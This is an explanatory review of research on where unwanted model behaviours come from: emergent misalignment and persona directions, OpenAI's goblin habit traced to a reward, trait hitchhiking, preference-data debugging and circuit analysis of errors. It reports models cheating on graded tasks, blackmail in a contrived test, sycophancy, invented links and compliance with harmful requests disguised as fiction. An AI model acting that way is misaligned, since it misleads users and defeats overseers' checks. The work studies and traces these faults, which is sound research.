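A misaligned model gives more harmful answers to some questions than to others. To test how much a model's state before fine-tuning affects the outcome, Zhang and colleagues recorded its activations on each test question beforehand and used them to predict how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation between questions. The method worked with both the original chat model and the pretrained model it was made from.

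This is weaker evidence about the origin of misalignment than it may appear, because some questions leave more room for harmful answers. An answer about an overdose can be much more dangerous than one about a birthday card, and any good representation of the two questions would reflect that. The pretrained model's answers poorly predicted those of the misaligned model, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions. Fine-tuning therefore does not seem to simply restore the way the model answered before its safety training.

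In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) intervened on directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a chat model identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Answers about medicine, finance, sports and code all gave similar sets of directions, which overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

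Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers, so the directions alone can cause broad misalignment.

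However, the same intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. Removing the directions may have prevented the model from representing any reckless adviser, in which case it learned no narrow behaviour that could generalise. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment, so the finished model's misalignment did not depend entirely on them.

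Nadaf also looked for the origin of misalignment in the first update. On most test questions, the first step on insecure code shifted probability towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code presented as educational. But ordinary chat data produced a larger shift than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version, so the first step did not predict which data would produce more misalignment. In GPT-4o, Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment after training on the insecure code than on the educational version.

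### Tracing personas to pretraining

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model can already represent, the fine-tuning checkpoints can show when the character became influential but not when it first formed. It could have formed in pretraining or in the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. Nadaf's directions come from a finished chat model, so they don't show which.

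Other evidence favours pretraining as the source of the misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad examples, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training is not the source. Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment in one of two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a pretrained model that had not been trained to be an assistant.

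In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the kind of text that might have produced the persona features. In four open models, they found features that caused misalignment when used for steering. They then ran a million web documents through the models and collected the ones that activated each feature most. Many of these documents described fictional villains, domination or manipulation. Sarcasm features activated on mocking text about many different subjects.

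The models' pretraining data are secret, so Vetter and colleagues used a public collection instead. A document that activates a feature also did not necessarily help to create it. They also fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Fine-tuning on lightly edited human text produced few misaligned answers and usually many incoherent ones. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another language model wrote, using the same documents as inspiration, produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers. For Gemma 3, the highest rate was 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for questions and answers inspired by random documents at the same learning rate. The subject matter therefore contributed to the misalignment, but so did the format or style of machine-written text.

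Vetter and colleagues knew of no human-written examples that had caused emergent misalignment through fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues report that human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow did so. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, though even the upvoted answers caused some. Unlike the web documents, this data was already in question-and-answer form, which suggests that format may matter more than whether a person wrote the text.

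None of these studies examined checkpoints from pretraining. Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints and training data are public, so a researcher could fine-tune a series of its pretraining checkpoints on the same bad advice. If the persona explanation is right, the early checkpoints should learn to give the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned, and broad misalignment should begin to appear once the relevant features have formed. Early checkpoints may not write coherent answers, so the test would have to compare the probabilities they assign to prewritten good and bad answers.

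To test whether stories about villains are part of the cause, the researcher could resume pretraining from a checkpoint saved before those features formed and leave out such stories. A second run would leave out the same amount of unrelated text instead. If, after fine-tuning, the first model had learned the bad advice but remained aligned on other subjects, while the second became broadly misaligned, the stories would be part of the cause. If both models or neither became broadly misaligned, the stories would probably not be part of the cause.

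## Unwanted habits traced to rewards and training examples

Researchers produced emergent misalignment on purpose, but a developer who notices an odd habit in a released model has to work backwards to find the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the company's models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training. OpenAI compared outputs, rewards and training data, and did not report examining any neurons or features.

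### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when it was even bigger.

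At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. If they chose "Nerdy", a hidden instruction told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instruction could explain part of this, because asking for playful language encourages odd metaphors. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI looked at its reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a task, each answer receives a reward, and highly rewarded answers become more likely. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward designed to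 encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers that contained either word.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model used both words during training, with and without the instruction. Mentions rose together in both settings, by nearly the same proportion, and the company concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the instruction to responses without it.

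Later training could then spread the habit further, because OpenAI fine-tunes models partly on answers that models have written, and those answers can contain habits that a reward has made common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics as well, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

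OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. The company added an instruction to Codex never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

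### How well the comparisons establish the cause

The comparison of rewards is the strongest evidence. It used answers to the same task, which rules out the possibility that goblins appeared in tasks that earned high rewards anyway. However, answers with goblins were probably also more playful in other ways, and the reward may have been for that playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again would show whether the word itself raised the reward.

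OpenAI did not report retraining a model with only that reward removed, so its account does not fully pass the cause test. The fixes do not settle the matter either. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when the company retired the Nerdy personality, but this only removed the instruction from users' conversations and left the reward's effect on the weights unchanged. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. This fits the idea that the habit spread through fine-tuning data, though the two models differ in many other ways.

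### How an unrewarded trait becomes more common

Even a reward for playfulness alone would have made goblins more common, as long as playful answers contained more of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The AI safety organisation developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They want developers to be able to remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait instead of treating its symptoms.

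A related analysis had appeared in November. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also gives the change in a trait's average level over one training step:

change in trait level = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + average of (*ω* × Δ*s*)

Here *s* is an answer's score for the trait, such as 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it does not, and *ω* is the factor by which the training step multiplied that answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is the average of *ω* × *s* minus the product of their averages. It is positive if answers with the trait gained probability overall. The second term accounts for changes in the scores. It is zero in the goblin example because whether an answer contains the word does not depend on which checkpoint produced it.

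In an invented example, half of a model's answers are playful. One training step multiplies the probability of every playful answer by 1.2 and of every plain answer by 0.8, whether or not it contains a goblin:

| Answer | Share before | *ω* | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with a goblin | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Playful, without | 40% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Plain, with a goblin | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6% |
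| Plain, without | 48% | 0.8 | 38.4% |

The share of answers with a goblin rises from 12 to 13.6 per cent. The equation gives the same rise of 1.6 percentage points, since the average of *ω* × *s* is 0.136, the average of *ω* is 1, and 0.136 − 1 × 0.12 = 0.016. If plain answers had mentioned goblins as often as playful ones, the share would not have changed. Soubki and colleagues call this indirect effect trait hitchhiking.

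They tested the equation on a systematic error, following a user's wrong suggestions. A small Qwen model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with suggestions from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the final model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right only 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or when training included no suggestions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the final model. The equation's running total came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 is a change from ignoring wrong suggestions to always following them.

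This experiment passes the cause test, and the cause makes sense. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so a model that can't yet do the arithmetic earns more reward by following the suggestion. But the experiment did not include a search for the mechanism inside the model.

Soubki and colleagues did track internal features in another experiment, in which a larger Qwen model learned to solve word problems. They chose five features that were initially more active in correct answers, five that were initially less active and five unrelated to correctness. Over 20 training steps, the features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, although accuracy kept improving afterwards. To keep the second term of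 the equation at zero, the researchers trained only the layers after the one they were reading. In ordinary training the earlier layers change too, and a feature's direction can turn, as it did in the Pythia models. The researchers acknowledge that freezing those layers may be impractical in realistic training.

The Price equation cannot forecast a habit, because *ω* is known only after the training step. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. Per batch of training, the behaviour's weight on a logarithmic scale changes by

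Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where π is the fraction of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over other answers to the same prompts, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If κη is 0.5 and Ā is 0.4, a behaviour found in 10 per cent of answers gains 0.02 per batch, while one found in 0.1 per cent gains only 0.0002. A rare habit would therefore grow very slowly at first, which may be one reason why the goblins did not look alarming in November.

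### Predicting habits from preference data

After its models had learned to mention goblins, OpenAI looked for the cause. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tries to find such habits in the data before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studied preference training, which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the one marked chosen more likely relative to the one marked rejected. The study used Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 such pairs that Ai2 built for Olmo 3.

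Olmo's training process is open, so Goodfire could change one part of it and compare the result with the official models, as Ai2 described in September 2026. The paper's main experiments used Dolci to train a different model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The method does read the model's internals, but it reads them before preference training and does not follow them through it. The researchers run both answers in every pair through the model and record which features of a sparse autoencoder are active. They combine features that tend to be active together into concepts, and sort the pairs into groups whose answers involve similar concepts. For each feature, a pair scores +1 if the feature is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise. A concept's score is the average over its features, and the prediction is

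predicted shift = average score in one group of pairs − average score in all the others

Suppose a group contains 100 pairs about crimes in fictional settings, and the concept "refusal" consists of one feature. If the feature is active only in the rejected answer for 70 pairs and only in the chosen answer for 10, the average is −0.6. If the average elsewhere is 0.1, the predicted shift is −0.7, so training should make the model less likely to refuse requests of this kind. Subtracting the average elsewhere corrects for general differences between chosen and rejected answers, such as length.

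Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by having the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after training and measuring how much each concept had changed. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in these changes. More detailed predictions, made for particular types of prompt, accounted for 58 per cent, perhaps because many of these types each make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. Both tests used prompts from the training set, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would behave on unfamiliar ones.

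### Tracing and fixing the habits

The most serious problem was that preference training made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, even as it improved their general abilities. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces this partly to training pairs in which a fictional setting disguises the request. In one pair, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. In the chosen answer the model plays along, and in the rejected one it refuses. After training, the model went along with a request it had previously refused, which asked about illegally modifying a handgun and was framed as being for a thriller.

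The analysis also found habits that nobody had thought to test for. In answers on sensitive topics, the model began to include many more links, nearly all of them invented. It praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although it did not flatter users more overall. It also began to show enthusiasm for a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the nearby fish die.

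Goodfire tried several ways to stop a model learning an unwanted concept:

- Data filtering removes the examples or words that express it.
- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty in proportion to how strongly an answer expresses it.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the concept during training, so the model can learn to show it only when asked.

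The model became safer and more capable with the corrected data, but Goodfire could only partly reduce the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about physics.

The researchers also deliberately trained a model to mention goblins. They rewrote answers to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning prompts to mention them and did something similar with 5 per cent of the preference pairs. The model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated test questions. All four methods substantially reduced this. The experiment supports one part of OpenAI's account, because it shows that a small share of examples that mention creatures is enough to spread the habit widely. It does not test whether the Nerdy reward put such examples into OpenAI's data.

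*In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) used activations to find individual training examples behind a harmful behaviour in an earlier model, OLMo 2. Xiao and Aranguri represented each test prompt and each preference pair by a difference in activations, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched those of the test prompts. They checked the results by retraining the model on altered data.

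Goodfire reports results for a related method that uses a probe, also on a version of OLMo 2 that had learned to comply with requests it once refused. Removing the pairs flagged by the probe and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, while swapping their chosen and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78 per cent. The removal is better evidence that those pairs caused the behaviour, because swapped labels teach the model to refuse and might help even if the pairs had done no harm. The 37 per cent left after removal must have come from other pairs or from something other than individual examples.

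### When removing the examples fails

Data attribution works best when a few examples are responsible. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering out examples with an undesirable property often works surprisingly poorly. Engels and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, studied three traits that a fine-tuned version of Gemini had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

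They found that the date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the answers used for fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, but dropping the prompts did not. The other teacher's answers may have taught the model something that counteracted the traits, while the rest of the original teacher's answers continued to pass them on. If thousands of examples each contribute a little, a search for the examples responsible may find none whose removal noticeably changes the behaviour.

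One hypothesis that Engels and Nanda discuss is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text generated by a model with the same starting weights. They do not know which properties of the data still carry the traits after filtering. OpenAI's filter for creature words might have the same weakness, because answers from a model that tends to mention goblins could encourage the habit even when those answers don't mention them.

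### Why the goblins spread

A reward given in one setting does not always affect behaviour in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

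People are not yet good at predicting which habits will spread. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, by the LessWrong user megasilverfist (2026), describes an experiment that trained models to have more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on the others. The best forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.30 or 0.36 with the results, depending on how blank entries were scored. The highest possible correlation was 0.85.

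The goblin habit is especially puzzling given inoculation prompting. The Nerdy instruction already encouraged playful language, and the reward applied only when the instruction was present, so we might expect the model to have learned to mention goblins only when told to be nerdy. The instruction asked for playfulness but not for creatures, which may have made a difference.

Internal tracing could help to explain why the habit spread to responses written without the instruction. Reinforcement learning may have made "goblin" more likely wherever a metaphor would fit, whatever the instruction. Alternatively, it may have strengthened a playful character that then appeared without the instruction, much as fine-tuning on bad advice seems to strengthen a reckless one. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. This fits the first explanation,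 because adding 0.69 to the log-odds of a rare word roughly doubles its frequency, whether it started at 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent. But a stronger playful character could produce the same pattern, and the raccoons and pigeons suggest that the change was not limited to one word.

OpenAI could use a crosscoder on checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run to find features that make "goblin" more likely and see when they became influential. It could then ablate those features at successive checkpoints, with and without the Nerdy instruction. If a feature for a playful character were responsible, ablating it should remove other nerdy mannerisms along with the goblins. In that case, filtering out creature words would leave the character in place, and the model might develop a different verbal habit.

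## Why correct mechanisms are explained more often than errors

OpenAI traced the goblins to a likely cause without looking for a mechanism, whereas researchers know how curve detectors work but not what made them form. The table shows how these and the other main cases score on the three tests. "Partly" means the evidence covers only some of the behaviour, comes from a different model or lacks an important control. "Behaviour only" means researchers followed the behaviour through training but not the structure behind it. "Mistaken" includes behaviour that is unwanted rather than false.

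| Behaviour | Correct or mistaken | Mechanism | History | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting curves | Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Recognising bow ties with the help of hands | Correct | Partly | Yes | No |
| Completing German sequences | Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuing a repeated pattern (small models) | Correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naming who received the drink | Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
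| Adding modulo 113 | Correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing the right verb form | Correct | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Right answers in arithmetic | Correct | Yes | Partly | No |
| Missing white mushrooms | Mistaken | No | Behaviour only | No |
| Collapse when the learning rate is too high | Mistaken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra errors after early blur | Mistaken | No | Partly | Yes |
| Confusing damaged and undamaged categories | Mistaken | No | No | Partly |
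| Taking a frying pan for a wok | Mistaken | Partly | No | No |
| Copying the wrong name | Mistaken | Partly | Partly | No |
| Failing to combine isolated facts | Mistaken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing "are" after "The key to the cabinets" | Mistaken | No | Behaviour only | Partly |
| Wrong answers in arithmetic | Mistaken | Partly | Behaviour only | No |
| Gender bias | Mistaken | Partly | Yes | Partly |
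| Broad misalignment | Mistaken | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Following a user's wrong suggestions | Mistaken | No | Behaviour only | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests after preference training | Mistaken | No | No | Yes |
| Mentioning goblins | Mistaken | No | Behaviour only | Partly |

Seven of the eight correct behaviours pass the mechanism test, but only two of the 14 mistakes do. Six correct behaviours and three mistakes pass the history test. Correct behaviours have no such lead on the cause test, which two of them and five mistakes pass. Researchers had deliberately produced four of those five mistakes, so they already knew what to change.

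These cases are not a random sample, and someone else might score a few differently. But changing one or two scores would not eliminate the large difference in the mechanism column.

### Studying what models get right

Part of the reason may be that researchers choose behaviours whose correct algorithm they already know. However, they knew how to add modulo 113 and still had to discover that the network does it by rotating around a circle. They also found directions and attention heads that control broad misalignment, which has no correct algorithm.

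The choice of examples seems to matter more. When Nikankin and colleagues looked for the arithmetic circuit, they used only problems that the model had solved, to reduce noise. The circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, as measured by the score of the right answer. A neuron that matters only when the model is wrong could therefore be missing from the circuit without lowering the figure.

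*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on a task in which a model reads a sentence about Mary and John that ends "John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. With all the other heads ablated, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the right name. Three circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 per cent of the model's errors.

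An overall agreement score would hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. The model got only 884 of 100,000 sentences wrong, so a circuit that reproduced every right answer but none of the errors would still agree with it 99.1 per cent of the time.

The rarity of errors is not the whole problem, because circuits can still reproduce errors less well than right answers when the search includes many of them. In one test on difficult science questions, 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. A circuit with 1 per cent of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3 per cent of the right answers and only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones. In the task with names, giving errors half the total weight in the search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but reduced agreement on right answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

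Some of the gap arises because wrong answers are often close calls, which a small change to the model can reverse. On the science questions, a circuit for a Llama model reproduced 80.0 per cent of right answers and 54.9 per cent of wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues counted only right answers that were equally close calls, the figure for right answers fell to 46.7 per cent. But the same adjustment did not remove the gap in the task with names. One circuit for a coding task was an exception to the general pattern and reproduced a slightly larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

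### Errors with a sudden start

Correct abilities may be easier to trace because they arrive abruptly, whereas errors are what remains as accuracy rises. Induction heads and modular addition did arrive abruptly, but researchers have also traced the German circuit and the arithmetic heuristics, which developed gradually.

The second half, that errors are only what remains after learning, is also doubtful. The models began to prefer the incorrect "are" after "The key to the cabinets" within the same few hundred steps in which they improved on other sentences. Michaelov and Arnett describe learning as a series of hidden breakthroughs, some of which make a model much worse on particular kinds of sentence. They present the study as exploratory, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors are only a remainder. The failure to combine isolated facts does fit that idea, and it is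 the most fully explained mistake in the table.

Sudden changes may still influence where researchers look. For *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut chose checkpoints where average accuracy on grammar tests jumped or activations in the middle of the model changed noticeably. This is a sensible way to save computation, but if one error appears while another disappears, the average can stay the same. Researchers would then choose that checkpoint only if the activations also shifted.

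### Is there a separate error to trace?

A single heuristic can produce both right and wrong answers, as does the rule of choosing "a" or "an" by the next word's first letter. A search for a neuron specific to the error would then find only the neuron that also produces the correct answers.

Other errors do seem to involve separate parts of a model. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to close the parentheses in short pieces of code. For example, after "print(str(str(str(123", a model should write four closing parentheses, which these models represent as a single token. The GPT-2 models never got four right, although they were always right when the code needed only one or two.

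The researchers measured which answer each attention head and neuron favoured. Most were accurate for only one number of parentheses, but a few heads were reliable for several. In CodeLlama, one head was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent accuracy. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten of the more reliable heads raised accuracy from zero to about 100 per cent on code that needed three or four parentheses.

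Rai and colleagues conclude that faulty mechanisms had outweighed sound ones. The experiment shows that GPT-2 XL already contained what it needed for the right answer. It is weaker evidence about which parts produced the wrong one, because it strengthened good heads rather than ablating bad ones. A single neuron can also support a right answer and a wrong one at the same time, as one in CodeLlama did by raising the scores of three and four parentheses together. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) also attributes errors in multi-step reasoning to competition between attention heads.

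In the task with names, Zhang and colleagues found that the mechanism behind errors was partly shared with the one behind right answers. They restored 63 contributions from heads that the published circuit had left out, each at a particular position in the sentence. On new sentences, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced 17 to 41 per cent of the errors.

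The restored heads reproduced 137 errors, many of which depended on the object in the sentence. Suppose John gave someone a bone. When the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads took from "bone" with information from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The object affected the heads that normally stop the model from repeating "John". When the researchers copied only the altered signal from these heads into the original circuit, the usual name-mover heads chose the wrong name in 120 cases.

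The same heads therefore write both the right and wrong names, but the account of the right names omitted inputs needed to explain the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object matters. They also had no training history to examine, but Pythia models have a similar circuit and public checkpoints.

### When explaining a heuristic explains its errors

The table may overstate the imbalance, because an account of a heuristic also explains its errors if it predicts which inputs will fail. The letter rule predicts the errors "an university" and "a hour" before anyone tests the network. The account of two-step reasoning also predicts failure when the second fact never appeared in a combination.

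*The Validation Gap* (2025) studied how ordinary language models check worked solutions to simple arithmetic problems. It found attention heads that respond strongly when the digits of a calculated result match those of the final answer. These heads compare the numbers without redoing the calculation. A model that relies on them should miss an error that appears in both places, and all the models tested had considerable difficulty detecting such errors.

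The general account of arithmetic heuristics does not explain the model's errors, because it does not predict which problems the model will get wrong. The published circuit for names fails more clearly, because it predicts the right name for most sentences where the model chooses the wrong one.

Finding out which step fails can sometimes improve a partial account. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* used probes to divide agreement errors into those where BERT had not identified the subject's number and those where it had not identified the verb's. BERT's success at identifying the subject's number did not depend on how common the verb was, so any effect of a rare verb must arise at another step. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used probes to predict some mistakes before a model had written the first step of a solution. In these cases, the model had wrongly represented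 a quantity as necessary or ready to calculate. The probes don't show that these representations cause the errors.

### Checkpoints and the cost of using them

The errors that matter most to users occur in released models, whereas most public checkpoints come from smaller pretrained ones. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations (plausible but false answers) in six models without using intermediate checkpoints. For each model, they collected 1,000 questions that it answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. They then trained a classifier to separate the two groups using as few neurons as possible.

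Using fewer than one neuron in 1,000, the classifiers identified hallucinations on general-knowledge questions with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers using randomly chosen neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon right answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore think the neurons increase compliance in general.

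To find out where these neurons came from, Gao and colleagues applied the same classifiers to the pretrained versions of the models. The classifiers still performed better than chance, and later training had changed these neurons less than others in most of the models. These results place the neurons' origin in pretraining, but they cannot show when the neurons formed or whether the models hallucinated less before then. The researchers blame the next-token prediction objective, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, but they did not test this by changing the objective.

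A shortage of checkpoints does not explain the imbalance in the table, though it does explain why studies like this one stop where they do. Agreement errors, wrong sums and runaway repetition all occur in Pythia models, whose checkpoints anyone can download. Researchers studying broad misalignment can save as many fine-tuning checkpoints as they like.

Auditing data and rewards may also be cheaper than studying neurons. If a developer can stop a habit by changing a reward or removing some examples, they have little practical reason to find the mechanism. That would fit the cases of the goblins and the harmful requests, where the evidence concerns causes. However, nobody seems to have compared the costs directly, and retraining a large model to check a suspected cause can be expensive. Cost also doesn't explain the gaps in research on arithmetic and agreement, which aimed to find the mechanism.

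### Diagnosing a finished network

Researchers can often find the neurons behind a mistake without any training history. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, start with photographs that a network has misclassified. For each one, they look for the smallest change to the neurons just before the output that would produce the right category. If *ω* is the list of changes, they minimise

−log(probability of the correct category) + 0.1 × Σ|*ω*ᵢ| + 0.01 × ‖*ω*‖

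The first term rewards the right answer, and the others penalise large changes and changes to many neurons. Suppose the right answer, "sweet pea", scores 2 points below another flower. Raising neuron A's activation by 1 gains 4 points, and raising neuron B's by 1 gains 1 point. Closing the gap takes a change of 0.5 in A or 2 in B, so the method favours changing A. It then ranks neurons by how often they are among the five most important for a misclassified photograph.

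The method also generates pictures of what each of these neurons responds to. In a network trained on flowers, one neuron responded to a watermark found in photographs of sweet peas. A network that relies on the watermark may fail to recognise sweet peas in photographs without it.

A person then picks out the neurons that look irrelevant, and Ju and colleagues retrain only the final layer to rely on them less. Accuracy on the worst flower category rose from 33.3 to 58.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 84.3 per cent. The method worked less well on photographs in which water birds nearly always appeared against water and land birds against land. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 66.0 to 68.4 per cent, while a competing method that used extra data reached 83.6 per cent.

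A neuron can rank highly just by having a strong connection to the output, so the smallest repair may not identify the cause of a mistake. Retraining the final layer gives better evidence because it tests whether relying less on the chosen neurons helps, but a person still has to decide which neurons are irrelevant. An automatic score could not replace that judgement for water birds, because water and water birds also occur together in the photographs used for checking.

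Other diagnostic methods have similar strengths. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) simplified the final layer of an ImageNet network so that each category depended on only a few features. Setting one feature to zero corrected over 30 per cent of the misclassifications. For about 70 per cent of misclassified images, people agreed that the main feature of the wrong category was visible in the picture, so the network had often detected something real but misclassified the image because of it. *DiG-IN* (2023) found that a neuron earlier researchers had marked as irrelevant to fiddler crabs responded to sand.

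*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) sorted a network's errors by location, attributing 61 to the layers that extract features and 84 to the layers that use them. When the researchers deliberately damaged either part, the method correctly attributed most of the errors to that part. But when they moved the boundary between the two parts, it attributed errors to the later layers more often, regardless of which part was damaged.

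### What history adds

A diagnosis like the watermark one already suggests a way to test the cause. Someone could remove the watermarks from the training photographs, retrain the network and see whether it still misses ordinary sweet peas. This test doesn't require examining any intermediate checkpoints.

Some faults exist before training starts, so they have no learning history. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) describes a debugging tool that stores weights and activations throughout training. In one example, a developer is puzzled by a layer that never produces negative values. The cause is a function the developer added by mistake before training, which replaces negative values with zero. Storing so much data also takes a lot of space. Eighteen small networks trained on handwritten digits, with 11 checkpoints each, took up about 70 gigabytes.

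Training history is more useful when different paths could have led to the same finished network. Checkpoints of the billion-weight Pythia model show that most of its agreement errors appeared after step 2,000, although an earlier nearest-noun heuristic may have contributed to them. Someone who examined only the finished model might reasonably assume that the errors were left over from that heuristic.

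This also makes the cause easier to test. A researcher could resume training from step 2,000 with different data or a different learning rate and see whether the errors return.
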